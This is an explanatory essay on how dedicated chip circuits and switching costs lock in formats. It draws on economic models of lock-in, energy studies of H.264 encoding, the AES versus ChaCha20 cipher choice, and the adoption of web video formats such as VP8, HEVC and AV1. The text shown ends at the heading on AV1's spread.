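# How dedicated chips lock in formats and standards, and what this means for AI inference and hardware safety features

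## Formats, dedicated circuits and lock-in

A format is an agreed way of encoding data, such as a video stream or the numbers inside a neural network. When a format becomes common, chip designers often build dedicated circuits for it, which do only one job, such as decoding that kind of video. These circuits process the format faster and with less energy than software on a general-purpose processor. A newer format lacks this advantage until someone builds circuits for it too. Economists use the term lock-in for a standard that stays in use because switching is costly, even where its users would prefer a rival if they could all move at once. Dedicated circuits are one of several possible causes of lock-in.

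A phone's battery, for example, drains sooner when the phone plays video in a format its chip has no decoder for, because the main processor has to do the decoding. In 2024 YouTube began sending Android phones video in AV1, a newer format that gives a better picture for the same amount of data. PhoneArena's *YouTube switches to AV1 codec on Android for better video quality* warned of battery drain on older phones without an AV1 decoder. Most mobile devices had none at the time, Android Authority reported, although every major maker of phone chips had started to ship one.

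A chip has native support for a format when it computes on that format without first converting it to another. Without native support, the fallback is to run the format in software or convert the data to a format the chip supports. The efficiency gap is how much more energy or time a task takes in software than on dedicated silicon. The installed base of a format is all the devices in use that support it.

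The same terms apply to artificial intelligence. Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, and it mostly consists of multiplying very large sets of stored numbers. Quantization stores those numbers in fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory they need to about a quarter. A chip with no circuits for the 4-bit format can still run the model by converting the numbers back to a wider format as it goes. This still saves memory, but it loses the faster arithmetic that 4-bit circuits would provide.

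### Why a standard persists

Anyone who changes standards has to pay for new equipment, retraining and the conversion of old files. Each user faces these switching costs separately, whereas network effects tie users together, because a standard becomes more valuable to each of them as others adopt it. Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, adopts a distinction between direct network effects, where one person's use benefits another, as with the telephone, and indirect ones, which work through complementary goods. Video formats on phones depend mostly on indirect effects. A viewer benefits little from what the neighbours' phones can decode, but when many phones have an AV1 decoder, it becomes worthwhile for studios to publish in AV1, and a large AV1 catalogue makes it worthwhile for chipmakers to include the decoder in their next chips.

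That mutual dependence can also stall a new format at the start. A chip maker wants to see content before it gives chip area to a decoder, and a content company wants to see decoders before it pays to encode its library again. AV1 faced a similar problem. According to *VideoLAN Continues Legacy of Innovation with AV1*, published by AOMedia, the industry alliance behind the format, not all manufacturers were adding decoders quickly enough. VideoLAN, the group behind the VLC media player, therefore wrote an efficient software decoder, dav1d, as a bridge. Google sent dav1d to devices running Android 12 or later, and 9to5Google reported an estimate that most of them could at least play video at a modest 720p and 30 frames per second. TechSpot noted that a hardware decoder would still be much better, but a software decoder lets companies release content before hardware decoders are common.

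Adoption takes longer when two new standards compete. Rysman (2003), in *Adoption Delay in a Standards War*, modelled such a contest and found an equilibrium in which firms split between the two standards while consumers put off choosing either. With a single standard, everyone in the model adopted immediately.

### How early adopters can decide the outcome

The best-known account of lock-in is a small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, after four rejections from top journals, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. The first version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes two technologies, A and B, competing for adopters who arrive one at a time. Half of the adopters, the R type, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S type, prefer B. Nobody can foresee the order of arrival.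 Each adopter chooses the technology with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it, and each adoption raises that technology's payoff for the next adopter.

Let the technologies be two formats and the adopters device makers, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type maker | 12 + 2 × (makers already on A) | 5 + 2 × (makers already on B) |
| S-type maker | 5 + 2 × (makers already on A) | 12 + 2 × (makers already on B) |

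Makers follow their own taste until one format is four makers ahead. If an R-type maker comes first, it compares 12 for A with 5 for B and takes A. If an S-type maker comes next, it compares 7 for A with 12 for B and takes B. A's lead over B therefore goes up or down by one with equal odds. Once A leads by four, an S-type maker gets 8 more from A's following than from B's, which outweighs its natural preference of 7 for B, so it takes A as well. From then on every maker takes A, and the lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets four ahead.

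An S-type maker gives up its preference when the lead exceeds the size of that preference divided by the gain from each extra adopter. Here that threshold is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5. If each adopter added 4 instead of 2, a lead of two would be enough.

One of the formats is certain to win, but an observer can't tell from the table which one. When A leads by *x* makers, its chance of winning is (*x* + 4) ÷ 8. That is one half at the outset, three quarters if the first two makers both happen to be of the R type, and seven eighths if the first three do. On average, sixteen makers choose before one format wins. Without increasing returns (that is, with the "2 ×" terms deleted), the order of arrival would not matter, and the market would settle near an even split.

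Once a format has won, small subsidies for its rival don't change what makers choose. When A leads by ten, even an S-type maker is 13 better off with A, so a subsidy of 12 for choosing B changes no decisions, and each further adopter of A raises the subsidy needed by 2. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the excluded technology fail, while large ones may shift the whole market to it.

The winning technology may not be the better one. Arthur's 1989 article gives a simple example in which all adopters are alike. The first adopter would get 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, so it picks A, and so does everyone after it. But B's payoff rises faster with adoption, and B would have served everyone better if more than thirty adopted.

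The model assumes that adopters cannot postpone their choice and look only at past adoptions, and that no company owns either technology or sets a price for it. Arthur expected that beliefs about the future would usually worsen lock-in, since expecting a standard to win can cause it to win. He also acknowledged that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption level off. For chips, the most important assumption is that each adopter chooses only one technology. A phone chip can carry decoders for several formats, so its maker can add a new format without dropping the old one, though this takes extra chip area.

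Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied whether an industry would stay with an old standard when a better one is available. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), they found that it would not if all firms had complete information and the same preferences. With incomplete information it could, because a firm unsure whether others will follow may not want to switch first. They called this excess inertia. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they added users who already own products built to the old standard. The switch then has to be gradual, and those who move early bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. A phone maker that pays for a decoder while there is little to play on it is in that position. They also described the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which new users rush to the new standard and leave the installed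 base stranded.

### When persistence is harmful

A standard's survival does not show that it did any damage. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this objection throughout the 1990s. Their 1995 article *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* sorted cases of path dependence (early choices that shape later ones) into three degrees.

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects, and it was a perfectly good choice. A factory that picks a power system with full knowledge of the consequences may keep it for decades.
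- Second degree: the choice looks wrong in hindsight, but nobody could have known that at the time. People may regret the outcome, and it is expensive to change, yet no one made an avoidable error.
- Third degree: a better and feasible alternative existed, somebody knew or could have known about it, and the market still failed to take it.

Only the third degree is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it requires very restrictive conditions. In Arthur's example with 10 and 4, adopters who know the payoffs and expect a hundred adoptions can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is at worst a second-degree case. A market failure requires somebody who knows that B is better but cannot profit from knowing it. But an owner of B could profit by subsidising the first adopters and recovering the money from later ones.

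Liebowitz and Margolis took as their test case the home video recorder, which other writers had cited as a victory for the worse product. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used much the same recording technique in a larger cassette, which gave it more playing time. RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and VHS was outselling Beta within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had switched to VHS. Beta's early lead did not protect it because buyers cared about playing time. Liebowitz and Margolis also cite published tests that gave Beta no consistent advantage in picture quality.

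This is good evidence against the usual version of the story, but weaker evidence that third-degree cases are rare, because that depends heavily on what counts as feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis treat the cost of getting millions of people to agree like any other cost, so if agreement would cost more than it is worth, there was no error. Very few cases can count as third-degree under that test. Farrell and Klemperer, in their survey of the field, *Coordination and Lock-In*, are closer to Arthur. They conclude that competition between incompatible networks tends to tip to a single winner, that entry afterwards is often too hard, and that firms with an installed base probably seek incompatibility too often. Spulber thinks lock-in is rare even in electronics, since firms there have reason to make their products work together.

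The second degree seems the natural default for chips. Designers have to commit to a format before they know which one the content will use, and some of those bets will turn out badly even if nobody was careless. A format chosen this way can persist for years, but showing that somebody should have intervened takes much stronger evidence than showing that it persisted.

### What to ask of each case

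The theory implies that lock-in is possible but doesn't determine how strong it will be. For a format with dedicated circuits, the strength depends on five things that an observer can look up or estimate.

1. How large is the efficiency gap? If software handles the new format at a small extra cost in energy, the missing circuit hardly matters. If software drains the battery or cannot keep up with playback, the format has to wait for hardware.

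2. How fast do owners replace their devices? Suppose people keep a phone for four years and replace phones at a steady rate. If every new phone has the new decoder, half of all phones in use will have it after two years. If only a quarter of new phones do, the share is one in eight. Owners of working equipment also have a sound reason to hold on to it, as Liebowitz and Margolis point out, for as long as running the old equipment costs less than buying and running the new.

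3. How many parties must move together? A company that designs the chip, writes the software and supplies the content can switch by its own decision. A few firms can bargain with one another. A format that needs chip makers, device makers and publishers all at once is exposed to the waiting problem and to excess inertia.

4. What does conversion cost? A streaming service that keeps master copies can encode them again, whereas a household with a shelf of Beta tapes had to replace the tapes. Converters can help a newcomer get past an installed base, according to *Modeling the dynamics of network technology adoption and the role of converters*, but they cost money to develop and run, and they can reduce performance.

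5. Who owns the format? An owner can pay early adopters to join, and can also use the same means to keep a better rival out. In a 1986 article Katz and Shapiro found that if only one of two competing technologies has a sponsor, it has a strategic advantage and may win even if it is inferior. If neither has one, the technology that is better today tends to win, and if both do, the advantage passes to the one that will be better tomorrow. A format that belongs to nobody needs some other party to carry the early losses, as VideoLAN did in part for AV1 by writing a decoder.

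## Why software rarely matches a dedicated circuit

The efficiency gap comes mostly from the work a general-purpose processor does besides the calculation itself. The processor runs a program one instruction at a time, and a typical instruction does something small, such as adding two numbers. To do that addition, the processor reads the instruction from on-chip memory, works out which operation it calls for, fetches the two numbers from storage slots called registers, adds them in its arithmetic unit and writes the result back. It repeats all these steps for the next addition, even when only the numbers have changed.

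A dedicated circuit skips most of these steps. Its designers know in advance which numbers it will add and where each sum goes, so they can wire one unit straight to the next and leave out the instructions. They can also match each unit's width to its data. A pixel's brightness usually fits in 8 bits, and an 8-bit adder uses far less energy than the wider arithmetic unit of a general processor.

### The energy cost of encoding a video frame

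*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) measured the gap for an encoder of H.264, a video format that nearly every phone and computer can now play. The encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, looks for the closest match to each block in an earlier frame, refines the match to a quarter of a pixel, and compresses the remaining difference. The starting design encoded 720p video on four small general-purpose processors and used 92% of its energy to find and refine matches.

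Encoding one frame of H.264 video in software took about 8.6 billion instructions, at about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. That is 1.2 joules a frame, or 36 watts at 30 frames a second, while a whole phone chip can use only about 1 watt. A chip built only to encode H.264 used one five-hundredth of the energy. Better programming would not have closed the gap. Highly optimised H.264 software on an Intel Pentium 4 also needed over 500 times the energy of the dedicated chip, even though it took shortcuts that made its compression 20% less efficient.

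The arithmetic used very little energy. H.264 works mostly with whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, and one operation on them takes a few tenths of a picojoule. The rest of the energy went to overhead, which had no single cause. Removing the reading and decoding of instructions would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Removing everything except the arithmetic units would have improved it by a factor of 20, still far short of 500.

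The team then changed the processors in two steps. First they added instructions, like those in ordinary processors, that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, in this case between 8 and 18. They also let the processors start two or three operations per cycle and fused common sequences into single instructions. Energy use fell by a factor of ten, to about 50 times that of the dedicated chip. Around 90% of that energy still went to overhead. If 16 additions share 140 picojoules, each still uses almost 9, many times what the addition itself needs. The last stage of encoding, which packs the results into a stream of bits, gained almost nothing because its steps must run one after another.

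In the second step, they built units for specific parts of H.264. To find matches, they added an array that compares all 256 pixels of a block in one cycle. Special registers feed it whole blocks and can shift the picture in any of four directions, so the next comparison needs hardly any new data. To refine matches, H.264 estimates values between pixels with a filter that uses six neighbouring pixels. The team built a six-slot register connected to a six-input multiplier and adder for this. With these units, one instruction could trigger hundreds of operations. The finished design matched the dedicated chip's speed in a similar area and used no more than three times as much energy.

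This second step removes most of the flexibility. Wide parallel instructions help with almost any job that repeats one operation over many numbers, including video formats that nobody has designed yet. The six-slot register helps only with a six-pixel filter, so a later format with an eight-pixel filter would have to use the ordinary instructions for filtering. Fixing the path of the data when the chip is designed causes both the saving and the loss of generality. Hameed and colleagues are more optimistic, because their special units sit inside a programmable processor and a developer can still change the algorithm around them. But they needed two or three such units for each part of H.264, and they concede that some people would call the result a dedicated chip inside a processor.

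The factor of 500 applies to video encoding and does not hold for every task. A device that only plays video, for example, never has to search for matching blocks. The gap also shrinks when each calculation takes a lot of energy. Operations on floating-point numbers, which can represent fractions and very large values, use about ten times as much energy as those on small whole numbers, so a processor that does ten of them at once is already close to the best possible efficiency. And if most of the energy goes into fetching data from memory, a dedicated circuit saves little, because it has to fetch the same data. Hameed and colleagues expected programmers seeking efficiency to switch to simpler numbers and cut memory traffic, which would bring the large gap back. Quantization moves AI inference in that direction.

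### When a specialised chip pays for itself

A large saving is worth pursuing only if enough people will buy the chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, modelled the choice between a specialised chip and a general-purpose one. The specialised chip is faster from the start, but fewer buyers share its development cost, so each chip is more expensive. For the same money, a buyer could get a general-purpose chip now and better ones later.

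Let *S* be the speed-up from specialising, *g* the yearly improvement of general chips, and *T* the number of years a buyer must keep the specialised chip for the two options to cost the same. The specialised chip breaks even when

S = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over those *T* years, counting today's as 1. The number of years depends on the costs:

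T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (c × N))

Here *m* is how long a buyer keeps a general chip, *F* is the fixed cost of developing a specialised chip, *c* is the cost of making one chip of either type, and *N* is the number of specialised chips produced. The 2 comes from Intel's accounts, in which fixed costs are about as large as the cost of making the chips.

Thompson and Spanuth put *F* at $30 million, *c* at $50 and *m* at four years. Suppose a company makes 81,000 specialised chips. Each chip's share of the fixed cost is $370, which brings its total cost to $420, compared with $100 for a general chip. For $420, a buyer could get 4.2 general chips, which would last 16.8 years if used one after another. If general chips improve by 8% a year, their average performance over that time is about twice today's, so a specialised chip has to be about twice as fast as today's general chip to break even. If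 they improve by 48% a year, it has to be about 110 times as fast.

Both rates are historical. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a company would have to make at each rate:

| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
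|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The smallest volumes are somewhat doubtful because buyers would have to keep the chips for so long to break even. A run of 81,000 chips would have to stay in use for almost 17 years and, by the same formula, a run of 15,000 for 82 years. At a million chips, each costs $80, less than a general chip, and a speed-up of about 13% is enough to break even at the slower rate of improvement. A video decoder in a phone should be even easier to justify, because it is one block on a chip that the phone needs anyway.

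Demand can also build up over time, as long as the calculation stays the same. If the calculation changes often, each chip becomes obsolete before it recovers its cost. A published standard fixes the calculation for years, which removes much of that risk and makes formats unusually good candidates for dedicated circuits.

Moving software to a new chip costs money too. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million. This expense discourages users from switching to specialised chips, and from switching back once they have moved.

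### Fast and slow lanes

General-purpose chips improved for decades because almost everyone bought them. Sales paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers. Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has reversed. Once improvement slows, more users can justify specialised chips, and each user who switches leaves less money for improving general ones. Computing then splits into a fast lane of applications with specialised chips and a slow lane of applications that remain on general processors, which improve less and less.

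Some applications stay on general-purpose chips for technical reasons. Databases are widely used, but their transactions arrive unpredictably and a chip cannot safely process them in parallel. If it processed two $100 withdrawals from an account holding $125 at the same time, both could succeed. Climate modellers could benefit from specialised chips, but there are too few of them to pay for the development. In other fields, thousands of small users might together have enough demand but no way to pool it, although cloud companies can help by renting out specialised chips. Users also adapt to whatever chips exist. Deep learning took off after researchers ran it on graphics chips, an example of what AI researchers call the hardware lottery.

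The evidence is stronger for the slowdown than for the self-reinforcing cycle. Specialised chips were spreading. By 2018 general-purpose processors took up less than 20% of the area of an iPhone chip, and the share of newly listed top supercomputers with specialised processors had been rising by about three percentage points a year. But Thompson and Spanuth themselves call the physical limits on shrinking transistors perhaps the most important outside cause, and those limits would have slowed improvement in general-purpose chips even if no users had switched to specialised ones.

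### Encryption with and without its own instructions

Web traffic offers a natural experiment because browsers and servers can encrypt it with either of two ciphers, only one of which has its own processor instructions. Intel processors have had instructions for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) since 2010. ChaCha20, which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein published in 2008, uses only the wide parallel instructions available to any software. On the web, each cipher is paired with a method for detecting tampering, as AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305.

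On phones without AES instructions, ChaCha20 was about three times as fast as AES. In Google's tests, a Galaxy Nexus phone managed 24.1 megabytes a second with AES-GCM and 75.3 with ChaCha20-Poly1305, according to CIO's *Google speeds up encrypted Web communications in Chrome on Android*. Cloudflare's *Do the ChaCha* (2015) reports that the same phone took 41.6 milliseconds to decrypt one megabyte with AES and 13.2 with ChaCha20. These times work out to about the same speeds and probably come from the same test.

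*Adiantum* (Crowley and Biggers, 2018) reports an even larger difference on the Cortex-A7, a processor common in cheap phones. ChaCha20 took 11.2 processor cycles per byte, while AES, with a longer key and in the form that suits disk storage, took 48.9 to encrypt and 58.6 to decrypt. Part of the reason is security. Fast AES software, unlike ChaCha20, looks up values in tables, and the time each lookup takes can reveal information about the key. Programmers can avoid the tables, but the software then runs more slowly.

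AES is generally faster than ChaCha20 on processors with dedicated AES instructions. Cloudflare's *It takes two to ChaCha (Poly)* (2016) found that AES was faster on Intel server processors for any record longer than 320 bytes, though ChaCha20 still took under 2 cycles per byte. The two ciphers differ in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AES instructions, but it does show that a cipher without its own circuit can come close in speed. ChaCha20's operations suit wide parallel instructions, so software captures much of the gain that a circuit would bring. The bit-packing stage of H.264 suits them poorly, so software captures little of that gain. How far a rival lags therefore depends on its own design as well as on the incumbent's circuits.

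Google adopted ChaCha20 quickly because it controlled both the browser and the servers. Its engineers began the work in March 2013, and by February 2014 almost all encrypted connections from Chrome on Android to Google's sites used the new cipher (Bursztein, 2014). Meanwhile, chip makers were adding AES instructions to phones. Apple's phones had them from the iPhone 5s onwards, so Cloudflare thought Apple was unlikely to adopt ChaCha20. *Introducing Adiantum* (Crowley and Biggers, 2019) reported that most new Android devices had them by 2019. ChaCha20 no longer had a speed advantage on phones with these instructions. Cloudflare's servers use the cipher each device prefers, so newer phones that prefer AES get it, and older ones can keep using ChaCha20.

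Both ciphers survive mainly because browsers and servers negotiate which one to use. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the ciphers it supports and the server picks one, so no user has to wait for others to switch. Each connection also encrypts its data afresh, so no old content is tied to the losing cipher. Supporting a second cipher takes some extra software but no extra chip area. In April 2016, when Chrome was still the only browser with ChaCha20, almost 20% of requests to sites served by Cloudflare used it. Cloudflare also valued it as a backup in case someone broke AES-GCM, which would make it useful even if it were slower.

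Cheap phones were another reason to keep ciphers that run well in software. Many still lacked AES instructions in 2018, and software AES was too slow to encrypt everything on the phone. ChaCha20 could not directly replace it, because disk encryption has no room for the extra data the cipher normally needs with each message. Crowley and Biggers built Adiantum around a faster variant of ChaCha20 and used AES only once per message. On the Cortex-A7, Adiantum decrypted at 10.6 cycles per byte, more than five times as fast as AES.

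### How far ahead a rival has to be

Suppose a circuit built for an established format uses one fiftieth of the energy that software would need for the same work. A new format running in software then saves energy only if it needs less than a fiftieth of the work. Formats that compress better often need more work, so the data they save, or some other benefit, has to be worth more than the extra energy.

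How much the ratio matters depends on the size of the task. Streaming video at 5 megabits a second means decrypting 0.625 megabytes every second. On the Galaxy Nexus, that would take 26 milliseconds of processor time per second with AES in software and 8 with ChaCha20. Even with AES, the processor would be free more than 97% of the time, so few users would notice the threefold gap. Encoding the video in software is a much larger task, which would take 36 watts on a general-purpose design like the one Hameed and colleagues started from.

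Unless a rival's advantage over the incumbent exceeds the gap between software and a dedicated circuit, it needs faster general processors or a circuit of its own to compete. If general processors improved by 48% a year while the incumbent's circuit stayed the same, software would close a 50-fold gap in ten years. At 8% a year, it would take 51 years. Developing a circuit for the rival is faster, but Google still spent 15 months developing its first AI chip from scratch, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Adoption of a phone format is also delayed until people replace their phones, which Americans did every 23 months on average in 2014 and every 31 months in 2018.

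## Video formats and the devices that decode them

H.264 dates from 2003. Google released VP8 in 2010 as a royalty-free rival and later replaced it with VP9. HEVC, the official successor to H.264, came out in January 2013, and AV1 followed in 2018. Streaming Media's *The State of the Video Codec Market 2025* reports that AV1 needs 59% less data than H.264 for the same picture, and 38% less than HEVC. But H.264 was still the most-used format on Netflix in December 2025, according to Streaming Media Blog's *Netflix Says AV1 Codec Now Powers 30% of Netflix VOD Streaming* (2025).

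H.264 has remained in wide use partly because nearly every device has a circuit to decode it. Publishers had also encoded most of their existing video in it, and several rival formats ran into patent trouble.

### The dispute over web video, 2010 to 2013

Around 2010, most web video played through plug-ins such as Adobe's Flash. HTML5, a new version of the language for writing web pages, would let browsers play video themselves, but browser makers could not agree on a video format. Apple's Safari and Microsoft's Internet Explorer 9 played H.264. Opera and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, refused to support it because its patent holders charged royalties.

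Google had bought On2, the company that developed VP8, and made VP8 the video part of a free format, WebM. In January 2011, Chromium Blog's *HTML Video Codec Support in Chrome* (2011) announced that Chrome would stop playing H.264 in HTML5 pages within a couple of months. It praised WebM's rapid improvement and its adoption by hardware vendors. Three days later, Google answered its critics in Chromium Blog's *More about the Chrome HTML Video Codec Change* (2011). Google wrote that it could afford the H.264 royalties but start-ups might not be able to, and that nobody could guarantee the fees would stay the same. It conceded that H.264 had broader support among publishers and hardware makers. Critics had also objected that publishers would need two copies of every video. Google replied that publishers already needed a second format to reach Firefox and Opera, and that most already made several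 versions for different devices.

Fourteen months later, Chrome still played H.264. Brendan Eich, a senior figure at Mozilla, explained in *Video, Mobile, and the Open Web* (2012) why Google's plan would have achieved little even if Google had carried it out. He observed that publishers typically encoded a video once, in H.264, and added a Flash player for browsers that could not play the file directly. Firefox users therefore watched H.264 through Flash, and Chrome users would have done the same. Viewers would hardly have noticed the change, so publishers had no reason to make a WebM copy.

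Phones had no such workaround. Adobe had stopped developing Flash for mobile devices, so a phone browser had to play H.264 itself to show video on many sites. In March 2012 Andreas Gal, also of Mozilla, proposed in *hardware-accelerated audio/video decoding in Gecko (bug 714408)* that Firefox pass H.264 video to the decoders already inside phones. He argued that mobile devices needed those decoders for good battery life. This also avoided the royalty problem, because the phone's maker had already paid for the licence.

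Other Mozilla developers objected. Joe Drew argued that if the future of the web was mobile, accepting H.264 on phones meant giving up on free formats altogether. About 40% of Firefox's desktop users had Windows XP, which had no built-in H.264 decoder, so web developers could not have relied on Firefox to play it everywhere. David Baron warned against supporting every format a phone could play, because each one would make new browsers harder to build and give attackers more openings. Gal agreed with Baron and limited the first version to H.264. But he thought free formats had already lost, because hardly any of the video people wanted to watch was available in WebM.

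Even YouTube, Google's own site, offered only some of its videos in WebM. When Eich searched it for "cat", 704,000 of about 1.8 million results were available in the format. YouTube offered WebM only for videos without advertising, which excluded most of the popular ones. Doug Turner, another Mozilla developer, found that Vimeo and Dailymotion listed only H.264 on the pages they sent to Firefox for Android.

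Mozilla gave in and agreed to support H.264. Eich wrote that H.264 was "absolutely required right now to compete on mobile", and that phone makers would not even try a Mozilla phone that played only WebM. Baker (2012), writing as Mozilla's chair, defended the change by arguing that giving users a good experience was also part of Mozilla's mission.

Phone decoders mattered here mainly because they made it impossible for Mozilla to keep refusing H.264. The format was already dominant for video on desktop computers, where people mostly watched it through Flash and battery life mattered less. Mozilla could refuse it there with little harm to its users, but not on phones, and Eich judged that the first WebM decoder chips would come too late to help.

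The threat of patent claims also slowed adoption of VP8, Streaming Media reported. MPEG LA, which licenses many owners' patents as a bundle, called a patent pool, had invited companies to help form one for VP8. Twelve responded, but MPEG LA never formed the pool, according to LWN, a news site for Linux developers. In March 2013 Google and MPEG LA (2013) announced a settlement. Google received a licence to patents from 11 holders and the right to pass it on to any user of VP8, and MPEG LA gave up its attempt to form a pool.

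VP8 didn't take off after the settlement, which suggests that patents weren't the only obstacle. This is weak evidence, because Mozilla had already adopted H.264 a year earlier and people's phones had circuits for it. The settlement also covered one successor to VP8, and VP9 did much better. Android phones have supported VP9 since 2016 and Apple's since iOS 14, according to the video software company Fora Soft, and YouTube uses it for 4K video.

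### How long new decoders take to spread

Suppose that from some date every new device has a decoder for a new format, and that owners replace a share *r* of all devices each year. After one year a share 1 − *r* of devices still lack it. In the second year owners replace the same share of those, which leaves (1 − *r*)², and so on. The share of devices with the decoder after *t* years is therefore

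1 − (1 − r)^t

| Years | r = 0.25 | r = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 23% |
| 4 | 68% | 40% |
| 8 | 90% | 64% |

A replacement rate of 25% a year means devices last four years on average, which is plausible for phones once second owners are included. At 12% they last a little over eight years, which is closer to the life of a television. The formula assumes that owners are no more likely to replace an old device than a new one. If everybody replaced a device exactly four years after buying it, all devices would have the decoder after four years, rather than 68% of them. Real owners fall between these two cases, and how long publishers must keep supplying the old format depends on those who keep their devices longest.

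The formula also assumes that every new device has the decoder. If only a share *a* of them do, the result has to be multiplied by *a*. For AV1 on phones, the lack of decoders in new devices turned out to be the larger problem. The first phone chip with an AV1 decoder, MediaTek's Dimensity 1000, dates from 2019, but Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips had none until 2022, according to Android Authority's *The next big step for mobile video* (2026). Apple followed with the iPhone 15 Pro in September 2023.

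If every new phone from the start of 2020 had contained a hardware AV1 decoder, 73% of phones would have had one by mid-2024, assuming 25% of phones were replaced each year. Streaming Learning Center's *The Reality of Codec Adoption in Six Pictures* puts the real figure at 9.76%, using data from the device-tracking company ScientiaMobile. At the same replacement rate, that implies about 13% of new phones had a decoder. People were replacing their phones fast enough, but most of the new phones still could not decode AV1 in hardware.

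Cheap phones account for much of the shortage of AV1 hardware decoders. Low-end and mid-range models made up around 75% of worldwide phone sales when Meta (2025) published a white paper with Vodafone and Google on AV1 in phones. If only the remaining quarter of new phones have a hardware decoder, the share of phones with one cannot rise above 25%, however long publishers wait. The three companies urged chip makers to consider adding AV1 circuits, or a software decoder where that was not possible.

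### When a second copy pays for itself

A publisher that adopts a new format usually has to keep the old copies for devices that can't play it. The new copy therefore adds to the publisher's costs and has to earn its keep by reducing the amount of data the publisher pays to deliver. It breaks even after *V* views, where

V = C ÷ (p × G × s × d)

Here *C* is the cost of making and storing the second copy, *p* is the price of delivering a gigabyte, and *G* is the size of the old version in gigabytes. The new format saves a share *s* of that data, but only on the share *d* of views that come from devices that can play it.

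Take an hour of H.264 video at 5 megabits a second, or 2.25 gigabytes, and suppose that an AV1 copy costs $10 to make and store. The $10 is only an illustration. With the 59% saving from Streaming Media's tests, the number of views needed to break even is roughly:

| Share of views on AV1 devices | At $0.50 per gigabyte | At $0.005 per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 15,000 |
| 30% | 50 | 5,000 |
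| 90% | 17 | 1,700 |

According to Streaming Media, delivering video cost about $0.50 a gigabyte twenty years ago, and by 2025 a small customer could pay around $0.005. Cheaper delivery has made new formats harder to justify, because the same reduction in data now saves a publisher about a hundredth as much money.

Streaming Learning Center cites a rule of thumb that publishers wait to adopt a format until about 30% of devices can play it. The figure comes from a pro-HEVC study sponsored by InterDigital, which licenses video patents. In the example, 30% is the right threshold for a video with 5,000 views. A video with 100,000 views would recover the cost of its AV1 copy if just 1.5% of views came from devices that play AV1, while one with 1,000 views would not recover it at any percentage. A service with very popular videos can therefore adopt a new format years before a small service.

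In practice, publishers gain less from a new format than the example suggests. They have to test the format and adapt their systems to it, whatever the size of their audience. The delivery network's local stores, which keep popular videos close to viewers, have to hold two versions of each video. A phone on a slow connection often receives a better picture at the same data rate, so the publisher saves no money on delivery.

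YouTube, Netflix and Meta, which all belong to the alliance behind AV1, use the format heavily, but Streaming Media found few other publishers doing so by early 2025. In a 2023–24 survey by the video company Bitmovin, 8% of respondents said they supported AV1 for on-demand video, and another 32% expected to within a year. In the next survey, which combined live and on-demand video, only 13% reported support.

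### HEVC and its royalties

HEVC spread quickly in televisions because it could handle high dynamic range (HDR) and 4K video, which H.264 was not suited to. HDR video shows a wider range of brightness and needs 10 bits for each colour value, and 4K video needs better compression because the picture is so large. Televisions with both features appeared in 2015, two years after the HEVC specification. Streaming Media argues that people replaced their old sets with these sooner than they otherwise would have. The visible improvement in the picture raised *r* in the formula. It also gave publishers a reason other than delivery costs to make HEVC copies.

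HEVC did far worse on the web. Until 2022, Safari was the only browser that could play it. According to Streaming Learning Center's *HEVC Passes AV1 on CanIUse*, most premium devices from the previous three to five years had HEVC hardware by the time Chrome added support. Most publishers still avoided the format because they were wary of its royalties, even though the makers of televisions, computers and phones paid most of them.

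Royalties can also lead companies to disable decoders that are already built into their devices. *The AV1 video codec gains broader support* reported that HP and Dell disabled HEVC on some of their laptops in 2025 to avoid licence costs. *AV1, H265 support in 2026*, an analysis of over a million visits to a free video tool, also attributes a gap between browsers to licensing. It found that on Windows, 81% of Chrome sessions could decode HEVC, but only 56% of Microsoft Edge sessions could. Hardware is an unlikely explanation, because the two browsers share an engine and run on much the same computers.

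The same may have happened to VVC, the 2020 successor to HEVC. Philips sold several televisions with MediaTek chips that could decode it, but Streaming Media found no mention of VVC in articles about the sets. It suggested that Philips might have left the feature off to avoid paying royalties while there was nothing to watch in the format.

Formats that began as royalty-free can now carry licence fees too. The licensing company Access Advance has launched a patent pool that charges streaming services for using VP9 and AV1 as well as HEVC and VVC. According to Fora Soft, a British court will hear a dispute between Snap and Dolby in November 2027 over licences for AV1 and HEVC. The terms for H.264 are more familiar. Its main pool caps payments at $9.75 million a year and charges nothing for free internet video, and the new pools for streaming services do not include it. Google rejected H.264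 in 2011 partly because its future fees were uncertain, but by 2025 fees were less certain for H.264's successors than for H.264 itself.

### How AV1 spread

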